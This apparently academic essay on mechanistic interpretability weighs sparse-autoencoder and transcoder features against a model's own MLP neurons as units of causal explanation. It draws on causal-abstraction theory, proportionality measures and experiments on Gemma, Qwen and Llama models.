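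If each text contains at most one of the six concepts, a₁ is the sum of the features for (1,2), (1,3) and (1,4). Those three features screen off the neurons even with the direct weight, because y′ = 1.3c₁₂ + 0.3c₁₃ + 0.3c₁₄. The features therefore pass the test, but the explanation that uses them needs three units, while the explanation in neurons needs only a₁ and a₂.

The test is uninformative when applied to a whole dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly, because fixing all the features would also fix all the neurons, leaving no variation in the neurons that could affect the output. It is informative when a few features stand in for many neurons, or when the dictionary is imperfect. If an imperfect dictionary's reconstruction error affects the output, the features do not screen off the neurons.

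The architecture guarantees that every neuron passes a version of the test. Many combinations of the gate input g and the other input u give a gated neuron the same activation. The output weights multiply only the activation, so once it is fixed, g and u make no further difference to what the neuron adds to the stream. For features, however, researchers have to establish this case by case through experiment. Swapping or suppressing a feature tests only whether changing it matters. Testing the other half of Woodward's condition requires holding the feature fixed and varying the neurons beneath it.

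### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction extends this test from one feature to a whole explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to say when a system such as a brain or a neural network carries out a given algorithm. They start from causal models, which consist of variables and, for each variable, a rule that gives its value from the values of others. A neural network is a very large causal model, and a proposed explanation is a small one.

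Call the detailed model L and the simple one H. Two translations connect them: τ turns a state of L into a state of H, and ω turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. Then H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i in a chosen set,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

If we intervene on the detailed model, let it compute all its values, and translate the result into the simple model's terms, we must reach the same state as if we had translated the intervention first and let the simple model compute all its values.

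In the example, L contains a₁, a₂ and y, while H contains only c and y, with the rule y = c. Setting the neurons to (2, 0) in L translates into setting c to 1 in H, and both give y = 1. L and H also agree for every other setting of the two neurons. With the direct weight, H would need a rule that gives both 1.3 and 1.6 when c is 1. No rule can do this, so H is not an abstraction of L.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that simplifications in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level ones always break down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. They classify Yablo's pigeon example as merging values, since "red" merges scarlet and crimson. The four-neuron example uses all three. It drops neurons 3 and 4, merges neurons 1 and 2 into a pair, and then treats (1, 1) and (2, 0) as the same value.

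Researchers can't check every intervention on a large network, so they test a sample. In one common task, a network is given four objects and should answer yes if both the first pair and the second pair match or neither does. A natural explanation has one variable for "the first pair matches" and another for "the second pair matches". Suppose both pairs match in one input, so the answer is yes. The researcher runs the network on another input in which the first pair differs, and copies the activations that supposedly represent "the first pair matches" from that run into the original one. If the explanation is right, the answer should change to no.

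Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that come true. A low score means that the explanation is wrong or that the researcher has picked the wrong activations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also define an approximate version that allows for partial success by measuring how far apart the two sides of the equation are on average. Experiments can therefore contradict the claim that features are a legitimate higher-level description.

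Geiger, Harding and Icard report that an earlier search on this task found no sets of neurons in a trained network that behaved like the two variables. But rotating the activations in a layer produced some new coordinates that did. This supports explanations in terms of directions, though only for a small network trained on one task.

Dictionaries fit the definition less neatly than rotations do. A rotation produces exactly as many new variables as there were neurons, and one can change each of them separately. When there are more features than neurons, one can't change each feature separately. In the layer of four neurons, for example, one can't set the features for (1,2) and (3,4) to 1 and the other four to 0. Setting those two features to 1 requires a₁ + a₂ = 2 and a₃ + a₄ = 2, so the activations add up to 4. But keeping the features for (1,3) and (2,4) at 0 requires a₁ + a₃ and a₂ + a₄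 to be at most 1 each, so the activations add up to at most 2.

Geiger, Harding and Icard require interventions to be modular, meaning that one can change a variable without disturbing the others. The six features can't all meet this requirement at once, although the pair (1,2) and (3,4) can. Supporters of features could answer that the impossible combinations rarely matter, because few concepts occur together. The description would then be accurate for most text, but they would have to specify where it stops being accurate.

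### The choice of variables

Franklin-Hall accepts the interventionist picture of causes for the sake of argument but denies that proportionality favours higher levels. Those who find "scarlet" too specific tacitly compare it with everything that isn't scarlet, including crimson. Franklin-Hall compares it with cyan instead. Changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking, and each colour goes with one response. A variable with the values scarlet and cyan therefore satisfies Woodward's original two-part condition just as well as one with the values red and not red.

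The same trick works against features. In the version without the direct weight, we can replace the feature with a variable whose only values are "neurons 1 and 2 are at (1, 1)" and "neurons 1 and 2 are at (0, 0)". The output is 1 for the first value and 0 for the second, so the variable is perfectly proportional to the output.

One could respond by requiring a variable to cover all the ways in which the effect can come about. This would favor a variable with the values red and not red over one with the values scarlet and cyan. But a pigeon might also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. A variable whose first value is "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" covers more cases than redness does, so the requirement favors causes that are almost uninformative. The equivalent in a network is a variable that groups together all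 activation patterns with the same output. It would screen off every neuron, but it would only restate the output.

Woodward's later formulation says that, other things being equal, we should prefer claims that more fully represent how the effect depends on its causes. This counts against an explanation that mentions only scarlet and cyan, because it leaves out what happens with crimson and green. Preventing the overshooting requires a further argument. Food and colour can vary independently, which is Franklin-Hall's own criterion for telling separate causes from descriptions of one cause at different levels. A defender can therefore say that food and colour are separate variables and should stay separate.

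For a model, it also helps to require that one variable explain several effects. A variable that lumps together all the patterns that raise the logit of "Austin" explains only that effect, whereas a Texas feature should also help to explain the model's answers about the state's largest city or its governor. But Franklin-Hall is right that the explanation depends heavily on which variables we choose, and that the interventionist definition of a cause doesn't determine this choice.

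### Never more informative than the neurons

Gebharter and Eronen raise a different objection, based on measuring proportionality. They use entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the effect Y, H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the cause X, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about both together. All three are calculated from the probabilities that hold when someone intervenes on X.

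Disproportion = [H(Y|X) + H(X|Y)] / H(X,Y)

Specificity = [H(Y) − H(Y|X)] / H(Y)

A perfectly proportional cause has a disproportion of 0. The term H(X|Y) penalizes distinctions in the cause that make no difference to the effect. Specificity measures how much control over the effect one gains by controlling the cause, and its maximum is 1.

One of their examples fits the pigeon if it sees two shades of red and two shades of green, all equally often. The shade then has an entropy of 2 bits, and the response has an entropy of 1 bit. The shade determines the response, but knowing whether the pigeon pecked leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the shade. The disproportion is therefore (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for the shade and 0 for the variable with the values red and green. Both causes have a specificity of 1, because both determine the response.

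Gebharter and Eronen then show that a higher-level cause can never be more specific than the lower-level states that realize it, because merging states can lose information about the effect but never add any. In another of their examples, the higher-level cause is more proportional (a disproportion of 0.915 against 0.931) but less specific (0.158 against 0.195). They conclude that higher-level explanations can never be better than lower-level ones at answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The two are equally good only if the higher-level cause screens off the lower level from the effect, and they expect small differences to often prevent this in complicated systems such as brains.

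This is a serious objection to the hope that features contain causal information that neurons lack. For a dictionary on MLP activations, the neurons always determine at least as much about the output as the features do. But Gebharter and Eronen deliberately leave out practical advantages, such as being easier to grasp, easier to compute with or more general. People want these advantages from an explanation of a language model, since they already have the complete low-level account. A feature that is almost as informative as a thousand neurons could be well worth the lost information, but one that needs a long list of exceptions, as c did after the addition of the direct weight, may not be.

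### Any algorithm in any network

The definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated the translation between a network and an explanation may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom makes the definition trivial. If a researcher may recode each layer's activations with any reversible function before looking for the algorithm's variables, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it.

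The assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can. Different inputs give different activations at every layer, and for each possible output, every layer has some activations that would lead to it. The network is large enough to fit the steps of the algorithm in the right order, and it solves the task.

Roughly, the recoding can then act as a lookup table. Each input produces different activations, so the recoding can identify the input from them and fill its new coordinates with whatever values the algorithm would have computed. When someone changes one of these values, the recoding can translate the new values back into activations that produce the output the algorithm would give. The algorithm's structure may therefore be entirely in the recoding rather than in the network.

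Sutter and colleagues showed that reversible neural networks can learn such recodings in practice. On the task with two pairs, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy above 80 per cent in a small network with random weights. They also tested language models from the open Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million weights, on sentences in which two people appear and one gives something to the other. The model should continue with the recipient's name. The algorithm, which had a single variable for the order of the names, perfectly fitted untrained models of every size. A model with random weights can't identify the recipient, so the algorithm must have come from the method.

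The theorem doesn't apply if the recoding may only rotate or reflect the activations. Under this restriction, accuracy in the largest Pythia model rose as the model learned the task and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. This helps the case for features, because researchers intervene on them along fixed directions. But Sutter and colleagues point out that imposing the restriction means assuming that models store information linearly, and that there is evidence of exceptions. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps may learn part of the task.

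Dictionaries have another safeguard, because sparse autoencoders, unlike the recodings of Sutter and colleagues, are not trained to fit a chosen algorithm. But researchers regain some freedom to fit an explanation after training, when they select, group and label features with it in mind, and rival explanations may pass the same tests.

### Predicting new behaviour

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that lax definitions make it too easy for a physical system to count as running a program. They first suggest a favourable reading, in which the proof gives a recipe for changing a network so that its answers change as the algorithm specifies, and an interventionist wants that kind of control from a causal explanation. They concede that the recipe may be too complicated for anyone to use.

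They also give an example that shows why many people would want more. In a circuit for the task with two pairs, unit D₁ is on if the first pair matches. Unit D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂. No unit represents whether the second pair matches, but this can be worked out from D₁ and D₂, which have the same value exactly when it does. A reversible recoding therefore turns this circuit into the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results. But changing D₁ alone has no effect on the output. To imitate a change in "the first pair matches", one also has to replace the rule that computes D₂.

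Geiger, Harding and Icard think that this would be enough if we wanted to explain behaviour only on a fixed list of inputs. But researchers see a small sample of what a model does and want to know what it will do elsewhere. Suppose a child solves the task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up or down too. An artificial recoding gives us no reason to expect this, because nothing ensures that it will treat the arrows correctly.

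Sutter and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. A non-linear recoding they tested had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not appeared in its training. By contrast, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which causal variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

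This reply keeps the permissive formal definition and adds a condition about prediction, which doesn't favour features over neurons before either is tested. The evidence from currencies concerns linear maps trained to find particular variables, so neurons and a dictionary's features would each need the same kind of evidence. OpenAI's bracket circuit, which is made of the model's own units, has already passed a test of this kind, and explanations that use learned features should be tested this way too.

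## How far learned features coincide with neurons

The choice between features and neurons would matter less if they often coincided. When a transcoder feature has nearly the same input and output weights as one neuron, explanations using either one hardly differ. Early evidence suggested that this seldom happens. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic found in 2024 that 82 per cent of its SAE features had no neuron whose activation correlated with theirs above 0.3. The commenter thought this was good evidence for features but wondered about the other 18 per cent, which is a large number in a dictionary of a million. Some features are also active far more often than others, which a count of features doesn't show.

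Shabalin and Piotrowski drew attribution graphs of the same model twice, once with transcoder features and once with its most active neurons. Many features had a matching neuron that was active on the same texts, promoted the same tokens and had similar connections in the graph.

### When a feature counts as a neuron

To count such pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski compare weights. A feature f has an input direction e and an output direction d, and a neuron pole has the input direction W_up ± W_gate and the output direction ±W_down. They call f a neuron feature if both directions are close to those of one and the same neuron i:

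cos(e_f, W_up,i ± W_gate,i) > t and cos(d_f, ±W_down,i) > t

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most of the experiments use a cutoff t of 0.6 or 0.7. In most transcoders, a cutoff in this region falls in a natural gap between a large group of features that barely resemble any neuron and a tight cluster of features that strongly resemble one on both the input and output sides.

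That cluster can't be due to chance. In the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3, the vectors have 2,560 entries, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and even a random direction's best match among a layer's 20,480 neuron poles would rarely exceed 0.1. But a cosine of 0.7 is a fairly loose standard, because a feature that only just meets it has about half of its squared length in directions perpendicular to the neuron's.

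Similar weights also don't guarantee similar activations. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that how similar two SAE features' output directions are can vary independently of how similar their activation patterns are, even if the SAE reconstructs its input exactly. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore sampled 301 feature-neuron pairs whose output directions matched closely but whose input directions matched to varying degrees. For each pair, they measured the probability that the neuron is more active on a random token where the feature is on than on one where it is off. The median was 0.977, but 29 per cent of the pairs scored below 0.7. The median was only about 0.61 for pairs with an input cosine between 0.3 and 0.5, compared with 0.998 for those above 0.85. The definition therefore needs to require similar input directions as well as similar output directions.

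Even a feature that matches a neuron well behaves somewhat differently from it. The typical neuron feature is active only about a third as often as its neuron ranks among the 32 most active in the layer. When a neuron feature is the strongest feature at a token, its neuron typically ranks about 12th in the layer. When the feature is the 32nd strongest, its neuron ranks around 250th, so a neuron circuit that keeps only the top 64 neurons per layer would often leave that neuron out.

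### How common neuron features are

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion weights. With a cutoff of 0.7, neuron features are a minority of every dictionary, but they account for a much larger share of activations, meaning the occasions on which some feature is active. The pattern is clearest in four transcoders for Gemma 3, which all have 262,000 features per layer:

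| Gemma 3 model | Share of the dictionary, second half of the layers | Share of activations, first half | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| 4 billion | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| 12 billion | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
| 27 billion | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |

The dictionary share grows with model size mainly because bigger models have more neurons per layer while the transcoders stay the same size. Within the 4-billion-weight model, the share of activations rises from near zero in the earliest layers to over half from the middle layers onwards.

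In the second half of the layers, neuron features account for an average of 14 to 59 per cent of activations, depending on the transcoder, and for more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. In two, those for a small Qwen model and Gemma 2, the share is lower in the second half of the layers than in the first. The most striking figures are for a single layer two-thirds of the way through each model, at the looser cutoff of 0.6. At that layer of the largest Gemma 3 model, neuron features make up 37 per cent of the dictionary and 83 per cent of activations.

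Attribution graphs show much the same split. In the last third of the layers, neuron features make up about 40 per cent or more of the nodes for eight of nine transcoders, and 38 per cent for the ninth. Pruning the graph to its most influential nodes leaves this share roughly unchanged. In the first third of the layers, neuron features make up at most a third of the nodes, and pruning usually lowers their share.

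The training method also affects these numbers. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own transcoders on layer 22 of the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3. In top-k transcoders, which kept the 64 strongest features at each token, neuron features supplied 25 per cent of activations with a dictionary of 32,000 features and 13 per cent with a dictionary of a million. When they instead gave each feature a threshold, the JumpReLU design that Anthropic uses for circuit tracing, the share stayed near 47 per cent at every size. Neuron features therefore supply over half of all activations in the late layers of many public transcoders, but not in transcoders in general.

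### What the other features contribute

The larger claim is that neuron features are the only part of a transcoder that reliably corresponds to something in the layer it imitates. One piece of evidence is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output of a layer changes with a small change in each input. At a given token, each active feature of a transcoder adds one simple matrix to the transcoder's own Jacobian:

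J(x) = Σ d_f e_fᵀ, over the features active on x

A transcoder can predict outputs well and still have the wrong Jacobian. Suppose two inputs always have the same value in ordinary text and the layer uses only one of them. A transcoder that used only the other would make perfect predictions on that text, but it would mispredict the effect of changing either input alone.

Shabalin and Piotrowski flattened the two Jacobians into vectors and took the cosine between them. On layer 22 of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. In late layers, the same number of the model's own neurons, with no training, matched or beat the full transcoder. A sum of so few simple matrices cannot reach 1, but the neurons came fairly close to the best possible score.

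Neuron features predictably do well here because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of terms built from its neurons' weights, and neuron features have nearly the same weights by definition. The 0.05 figure is more informative, because a feature that faithfully combined several neurons should also have raised the score.

The second piece of evidence comes from training the same transcoder twice with different random starting weights. A feature counts as recurring if the other run has a feature whose cosine similarity to it is above 0.7 on both the input and the output side. In top-k transcoders with 32,000 features, 9,800 features recurred, of which 7,600 were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 recurred, of which 10,500 were neuron features. At each size, more than 90 per cent of neuron features recurred, compared with about 9 per cent of other features in the small dictionary and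 1 per cent in the large one. Making the dictionary 32 times as large only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring features, to 22,000, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles.

Starting weights also affect many features long after training begins. In a top-k transcoder with 262,000 features, the neuron features ended up roughly at right angles to their random starting directions, but the other features had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs, so many of them were still partly noise.

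This weakens the comparison between runs as evidence against the other features. If two runs learned the same input direction for some concept, but each feature kept a cosine of 0.6 with its own random start, the random parts would be unrelated. The cosine between the two features would then be only about 0.64, and they would fail to match. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that leftover noise makes their weight-based definition less robust.

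JumpReLU transcoders are a bigger problem for the claim. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred across runs and only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four-fifths of the recurring features were something else. In the one JumpReLU run with saved starting weights, most of the features that were ever active had also moved far from those weights, whether or not they matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these stable features. Until someone does, the statement in their abstract that only neuron features have a stable counterpart in the layer holds at most for top-k transcoders.

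### Copies that don't look like copies

Training doesn't always recover a network's units even when they exist, so a feature without a matching neuron might still serve the same function as some neuron. *Sparse Transformer* allows a clean test because at most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each of its MLP layers are active at a token. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a transcoder and an SAE on one of these layers, each with 8,192 features of which eight could be active. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and that of its closest learned feature was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, although the SAE could have rebuilt the layer's output perfectly by learning the neurons' output vectors.

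Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new MLP layers to imitate layer 17 of the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3. When the new layer had the same architecture and the same number of neurons (10,240), only 73 per cent of the original neurons had a match in it at a cutoff of 0.7. Halving the width once, twice and three times cut this to 28, 6 and 1 per cent.

The narrower copies still reproduced much of the layer's output. The copy with 2,560 neurons had no neuron with matching weights for about 7 per cent of the original neurons, but it still reproduced most of their effect along their own output directions. For example, one original neuron is active on opening brackets in asides. In the copy, a neuron for dashes and others for punctuation and digits together pushed the output in the right direction at the right moments. By analogy, a transcoder feature that resembles no single neuron may be part of an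 approximate copy of several, which would make it neither mere noise nor a discovery about the model.

Korznikov and colleagues also compressed their sparse layer into 1,024 ordinary neurons, each of which drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One ordinary neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon". If the neurons of large models formed in a similar way, the unmixed units would exist only in a network that nobody has, and a good match between features and neurons would show only that the transcoder had copied the mixtures. The Gemma experiments don't rule this out.

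### Better predictions from worse reconstructions

A replacement model should make the same predictions as the original. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse than transcoders on both reconstruction and prediction when they kept only the strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. They then added a trained correction to the output y of the pruned layer:

ŷ = W_recon y + b

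W_recon starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and training adjusts it to improve both the reconstruction of each layer and the model's final predictions. With this correction, the pruned neurons gave next-token probabilities closer to the original model's than transcoders did, in every model tested. The measure was the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. But the neurons still left much more of the variance in the layer's output unexplained than transcoders did.

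The two measures can disagree because reconstruction counts every direction in the output equally. Suppose an output has a variance of 9 along one direction, which later layers ignore, and a variance of 1 along another, which decides the next token. A method that reproduces only the first direction leaves 10 per cent of the variance unexplained but gets the predictions wrong, while one that reproduces only the second leaves 90 per cent unexplained but gets them right. When Shabalin and Piotrowski gave the neurons further corrections, such as a direct path from the layer's input, reconstruction improved but the predictions did not. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't matter to the model's behaviour.

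That is plausible, though the comparison favours neurons. The correction was trained partly on the same divergence that the comparison measures, and the paper describes no such training for the public transcoders. The correction is also sizeable, with about 6.5 million trained parameters per layer for the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3. It changes what each neuron contributes to the stream, so the phrase "the model's own neurons" is no longer quite accurate.

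Circuit tracing uses the replacement score, which is the share of the influence on the output that a graph can trace through its units instead of through error nodes. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders also scored higher than neurons on this measure, but the top-k transcoders did not.

### Probing for concepts

Another way to compare units is sparse probing, which tests how well a few of them predict whether a text has some property. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) helped establish the method. A researcher takes texts with and without the property, picks the k units whose average activation differs most between the two groups, trains a simple classifier on those units and tests it on new texts. This locates candidate neurons quickly, but the paper cautions that it offers little insight into causes and can pick up accidental patterns in the examples.

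Averaged over 113 tasks, which included sentiment, language and toxicity, neurons did better than transcoder features, even though a transcoder has many more units to choose from. This held in all nine pairings of a model with a transcoder, whether the probe used 1, 4 or 16 units. With one unit on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the average AUC (the chance that the probe ranks a random text with the property above one without it) was 0.877 for neurons and 0.849 for features. This fits an earlier result from *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which Shabalin and Piotrowski cite as evidence that neurons above a threshold can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks.

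The tasks that transcoders won were consistently about bigrams, pairs of words such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test from 1,500 bigrams, in which many of the negative examples contained one of the two words without the other. At the first layer of the same Gemma model, the best single feature scored 0.988 and the best single neuron 0.891. With eight units each, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.996 for features and 0.991 for neurons.

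The text on which each chosen unit was most active contained the right bigram in 75.6 per cent of cases for features and 0.0 per cent for neurons. This gap is the clearest advantage of features in the comparison, and it is a reason for some suspicion of neurons' good probing scores. A neuron can help tell "social security" from "social" followed by something else without being about social security. Some features score much lower, however. On a Qwen model, the figure was only 2.6 per cent for an ordinary top-k transcoder and 21.7 per cent for a version trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once.

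Whether the model itself uses a unit for each of these phrases is a separate question, on which Shabalin and Piotrowski remain uncertain.

### Cutting a neuron into cases

Sparse features also look easier to interpret than neurons. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained sparse features on what changed inside a Qwen mathematics model when DeepSeek turned it into a reasoning model. These features scored higher than MLP neurons on automated interpretability tests.

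Shabalin and Piotrowski's test suggests that such gaps may arise because a neuron's strongest activations concern one subject while its moderate ones cover several. They showed a language model ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked which unit a further passage belonged to. When all the passages came from the top of each unit's activation range, the model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features. When the passages came from across the whole range, it did noticeably worse with neurons.

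The word "red" gives an example. When the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and none of them is a neuron for red. One responds to "red" and "transparent", and also to "visibility" and "redirect". Another responds to colour words, and the third to words that sound alike, such as "ted" and "teddy". A top-k transcoder had two features whose most activating texts contained only the word "red". Four neurons combined rebuild the output direction of one of them with a cosine of 0.85, against 0.73 for the closest neuron alone:

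d ≈ 0.68 n₁ + 0.38 n₂ + 0.15 n₃ + 0.09 n₄

Here n₁ is the output direction of the neuron for "red" and "transparent", n₂ is that of the colour neuron, and the other two are those of neurons for similar-sounding words and the letter R. The feature therefore picks out when the ambiguous neuron is active because of a colour. But on the same prompt, the Gemma Scope transcoder had only features that copied the three neurons, including the one that mixes "red" and "transparent". The example shows that a transcoder can separate a neuron's meanings, but not that it usually does.

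Some evidence suggests that this happens more widely. In one of the top-k transcoders, when a feature was active, the neuron with the most similar input weights was among the layer's 128 most active neurons 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a transcoder in which each feature belongs to one neuron and can be active only when that neuron is. It left 22.1 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 19.5 per cent for an ordinary transcoder, but its predictions were slightly closer to the original model's. Much of what a transcoder adds could therefore come from dividing each neuron's activity into narrower cases.

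A dictionary may not be necessary to divide neurons' activations into distinguishable groups. A language model could tell apart the groups produced by k-means, a standard method for grouping data points, 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for the groups from a transcoder.

### Addition, line breaks and distress

Features can be compared with neurons more exactly in arithmetic, because researchers had already found the neurons responsible. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. It chose neurons that write a large part of their output into a small subspace that carries the result. With every other neuron in that layer set to zero, the model still got 86 per cent of sums right, down from 95 per cent when intact.

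Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same selection rule to the features of three transcoders for that layer. The rule selected 87 features in the widest public transcoder. Each of 63 features had an output direction close to that of one of the 28 neurons, and its activations closely followed that neuron's activations across all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99. The other 24 were less well aligned, and only ten of them were active on addition problems.

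Subtracting the contributions of all 87 features cut accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent, close to the 23.6 per cent that remained after zeroing the 28 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the drop to the 63 features that align well with neurons. They regard the other 24 as artefacts of incomplete training, since removing those alone had no noticeable effect. But removing only the 63 left accuracy at 75.2 per cent, so removing the 24 as well caused the further fall to 30.6 per cent, perhaps because each group can partly compensate for the loss of the other. The experiment shows that features and neurons lead to the same mechanism here, but not that the poorly aligned features can be ignored.

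A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found features that track how far along a line of text the model is and help it predict line breaks. In layer 20 of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, seven of the eight cleanest features of this kind rise and fall with a single neuron. A looser filter found 142 such features across all layers, but only 27 passed the test for a neuron feature.

Neurons can also be useful without a dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeatedly told a 27-billion-weight Gemma chat model that its answers to impossible puzzles were wrong, until it began to express distress. They used an attribution graph of neurons and a language model's judgement of the neurons' meanings to identify 41 neurons associated with apology or distress. Multiplying these neurons' output weights by −4 cut the share of conversations rated as clearly distressed from 66 to 31 per cent and left scores on two general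 benchmarks unchanged. This tested whether neurons are useful, but nobody ran the same procedure with features for comparison.

### Where the comparison stops

Apart from the distress experiment, the results come from base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, and mostly from English text. The evidence that neuron features alone match the layer's computation rests on the Jacobian, which describes only the effect of very small changes, whereas steering and ablation make large ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski also focused on strong activations at single tokens, so they would have missed a concept spread over many weakly active neurons or over several tokens.

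The figures for single-layer transcoders do not carry over to the cross-layer transcoders behind Anthropic's published graphs. In two small models with cross-layer transcoders, the features that least resembled a neuron also wrote the most to later layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that these links to later layers misrepresent the original model, but they call the investigation preliminary.

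Most of the strongest open models use mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Such a layer can have as many neurons as a typical transcoder has features. In Gemma 4, which has this design, the best single neuron was most active on a text with the right bigram in 20.1 per cent of cases, about as often as the better Qwen transcoder's features. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against training a transcoder on a layer unless the transcoder can have at least four times as many features as the layer has neurons, which in practice rules out training one on mixture-of-experts models.

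## What interventions on features show

A feature that doesn't resemble any neuron may still affect what the model writes. Researchers test this by changing the feature inside the model and observing the output, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas features with California features. How much such an experiment proves about causes depends on what the researchers changed and how they chose it.

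### One direction, many neurons

Changing a feature of an SAE trained on MLP activations changes the activations of several neurons at once, in fixed proportions that the SAE learned in training. For example, if the feature's direction has length one and is spread evenly over 100 neurons, raising the feature by 5 raises each neuron's activation by 0.5.

Changing a residual-stream feature affects neurons in later layers only through their inputs, so each neuron's response depends on what else the stream contains. Suppose a later neuron with input s computes ReLU(s − 1), and the feature contributes 1 to s. If s is 3, ablating the feature lowers the neuron's output from 2 to 1. If s is 1.5, the output falls from 0.5 to 0, and if s is 0.8, it stays at 0.

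Ablation can also put a layer into a state that no text produces. In the earlier layer of four neurons, the concepts on (1,3) and (1,4) together give the activations (2, 0, 1, 1), and the encoder wrongly gives the feature for (1,2) an activation of 1. Ablating that feature subtracts (1, 1, 0, 0) and leaves (1, −1, 1, 1), but a ReLU neuron cannot have a negative activation. Zeroing a neuron can have the same effect. If only the concept on (1,2) is present, setting neuron 1 to zero leaves (0, 1, 0, 0), which no combination of the six concepts gives.

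Suppose that subtracting a feature labelled "green" stops a model from answering "green". The direction evidently matters on that prompt. The label also implies what should happen on other prompts, including those where nothing should change. To support the still stronger claim that the model itself uses this unit, researchers would have to show that activations on normal text vary along this direction and that later layers respond to it in particular.

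### Deleting one word's feature

Labels that name a single word are the easiest to check, because they predict which logit should fall when the feature is ablated. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, analysed 3.9 million features from six models and three families of SAE. They compared each feature's output direction with the model's vectors for all its tokens to find the small share that each corresponded to a single word, and ablated only those.

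They ran each model on 4,096 passages of web text, subtracted each single-word feature wherever it was active, and measured the change in the logit of its word. As a control, they ablated random features from the same SAE that were about as active but did not belong to a single word. In 178 of 208 layers, ablating the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls did.

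Cho and colleagues conclude that these features are causally necessary, but most of the effects were small. In the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2, ablation lowered the logit by an average of about 0.01 to 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.18 to 0.26 in the last quarter. Half of the ablated features were for content nouns, and only 13 per cent of those changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58 per cent of the features for numbers and digits. A change of 0.1 in the logit changes a word's odds by about a tenth.

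Some effect was likely, at least in Gemma, because subtracting a direction that points towards a word directly lowers that word's logit, as in Liu and Deng's ablations. Cho and colleagues therefore compared the features with others whose directions were equally close to a token's vector. The difference remained significant in eight of nine such tests.

They also found that the effect of deleting a feature depends on the SAE. They read off the word's rank from the stream at the edited layer, as if it were the last layer. For 96 to 98 per cent of the features in LlamaScope, a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, the rank after deletion stayed within twice its earlier value. The same was true of 62 to 71 per cent of the features for the two Gemma 2 models. This gap may come from the models, because the full-depth tests used LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model built from it.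 A comparison within two Gemma models avoids this problem. It covered 627 matched words, and deleting the feature from one family of SAEs disturbed later layers more than deleting its counterpart from another. If each SAE had found the model's own unit for the word, the choice of SAE should matter much less.

### Features that matter without a steady effect

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, asked whether removing a feature changes the output in the same way each time. They used three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, all trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2. For each feature they took up to 64 texts on which it was active and ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature. The difference is a vector Δ with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Their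 consistency score averages the cosine over all pairs of texts:

C = average of cos(Δ_a, Δ_b), over all texts a ≠ b

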